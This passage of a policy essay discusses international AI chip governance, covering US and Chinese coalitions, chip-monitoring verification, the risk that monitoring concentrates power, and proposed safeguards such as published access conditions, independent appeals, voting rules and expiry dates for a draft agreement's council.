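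ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that American officials drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI in June, urging them to "choose deliberately" between American and Chinese frameworks. A country that joined China's framework would probably lose its place in the American-led coalition. Coalition membership would be an unfair test for access to chips, because it would punish a state for whom it sides with rather than for what it has done with its chips.

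China's criticism would also apply to a council of two. In June 2026 Mao said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (People's Daily, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). But in May another spokesman had described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on governance (Gong, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the two powers lead and other countries also have a say, but the Executive Council would give those countries very little say.

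China has begun to build its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and planned joint AI centres with the African Union and a Latin American bloc, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). These offers address the wish for access, but none guarantees a supply of AI chips, which China itself lacks.

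Developing countries do not all share China's view. India signed the San Francisco Declaration and also belongs to BRICS, whose members include China, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for AI governance that is centred on the United Nations and meets the needs of developing countries. A government can reasonably want both American chips and a vote at the UN, and an agreement that made it choose would lose some potential members.

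The US embassy in Panama has presented a pilot system that checks the origin, custody and compliance of cargo for AI infrastructure, including semiconductors, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). Inspectors under a global treaty would need much the same records. If only Washington can read them, Panama helps the United States enforce its own export rules, but if Panama and an international inspectorate can also read them, the records could help show that Panama is following rules it accepted.

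### Whether monitoring concentrates power

A government that knows where every AI chip is could use that knowledge against its rivals or its own citizens. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse their draft agreement, because it requires moving chips into monitored sites and has officials track AI researchers' employment.

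Supporters of an agreement argue that having none is more dangerous than letting a few states control access to AI compute. Without one, a private company might build a superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. An agreement would give governments time to prepare institutions that could prevent this.

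This is a strong argument for having some agreement if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, governments would gain the new powers long before the danger those powers are meant to prevent. The reply also compares the draft only with having no agreement, so it is no reason to prefer two votes on the Council to seven, or to let the Council judge its own members.

Monitoring chips also threatens liberty less than monitoring people does. Inspectors counting packaged chips at TSMC need serial numbers and delivery records, most of which concern companies. Tracking researchers means interviewing them and watching where they work, which a repressive government could use as cover for harassing its critics. An agreement that began with factories would therefore leave most individuals alone, though it would slow research into better algorithms less than tracking researchers would.

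### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to publish the conditions for access. The San Francisco Declaration protects items that would give a hostile actor a material military or intelligence advantage, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Under that wording, the members decide who is hostile. A chip agreement could instead list a few duties that inspectors can check, such as registering large clusters and reporting missing chips, and require suppliers to approve sales to any state that fulfils them.

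A state that loses access should be able to appeal to judges whom neither the Council nor the supplier can remove. Each judge could stay in office until a successor took over, so that no state could halt appeals by blocking appointments. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, which required consensus. Suppliers could pause new deliveries during an appeal, but the judges would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, or the pause would itself become a sanction.

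Enforcement should require several parties' approval, and the accused state should not vote. On a seven-member council, stopping chip deliveries to the United States or China might require five of the other six votes. Both would probably resist this rule, since the other members could then decide against them. They might first accept it for inspections, which do less harm if the accusation is false. No voting rule can restrain a great power that believes its survival is at stake, as Scher and colleagues concede, but the other members could refuse to call its action lawful.

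The most difficult safeguard is an expiry date. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its members then had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, after South Africa helped broker a compromise that included stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. In doing so, states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat to let the treaty lapse, which was one of their few ways to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

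The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues would lift its restrictions only when certain conditions were met, such as several years of success in making AI safe. If the whole agreement expired on a fixed day, states might stockpile chips for a race. Instead, the inspections and training limits could continue while the Council's special powers lapsed every five years unless a majority of all members renewed them. Each renewal vote would give states without chip factories an opportunity to demand the computing time they had been promised.
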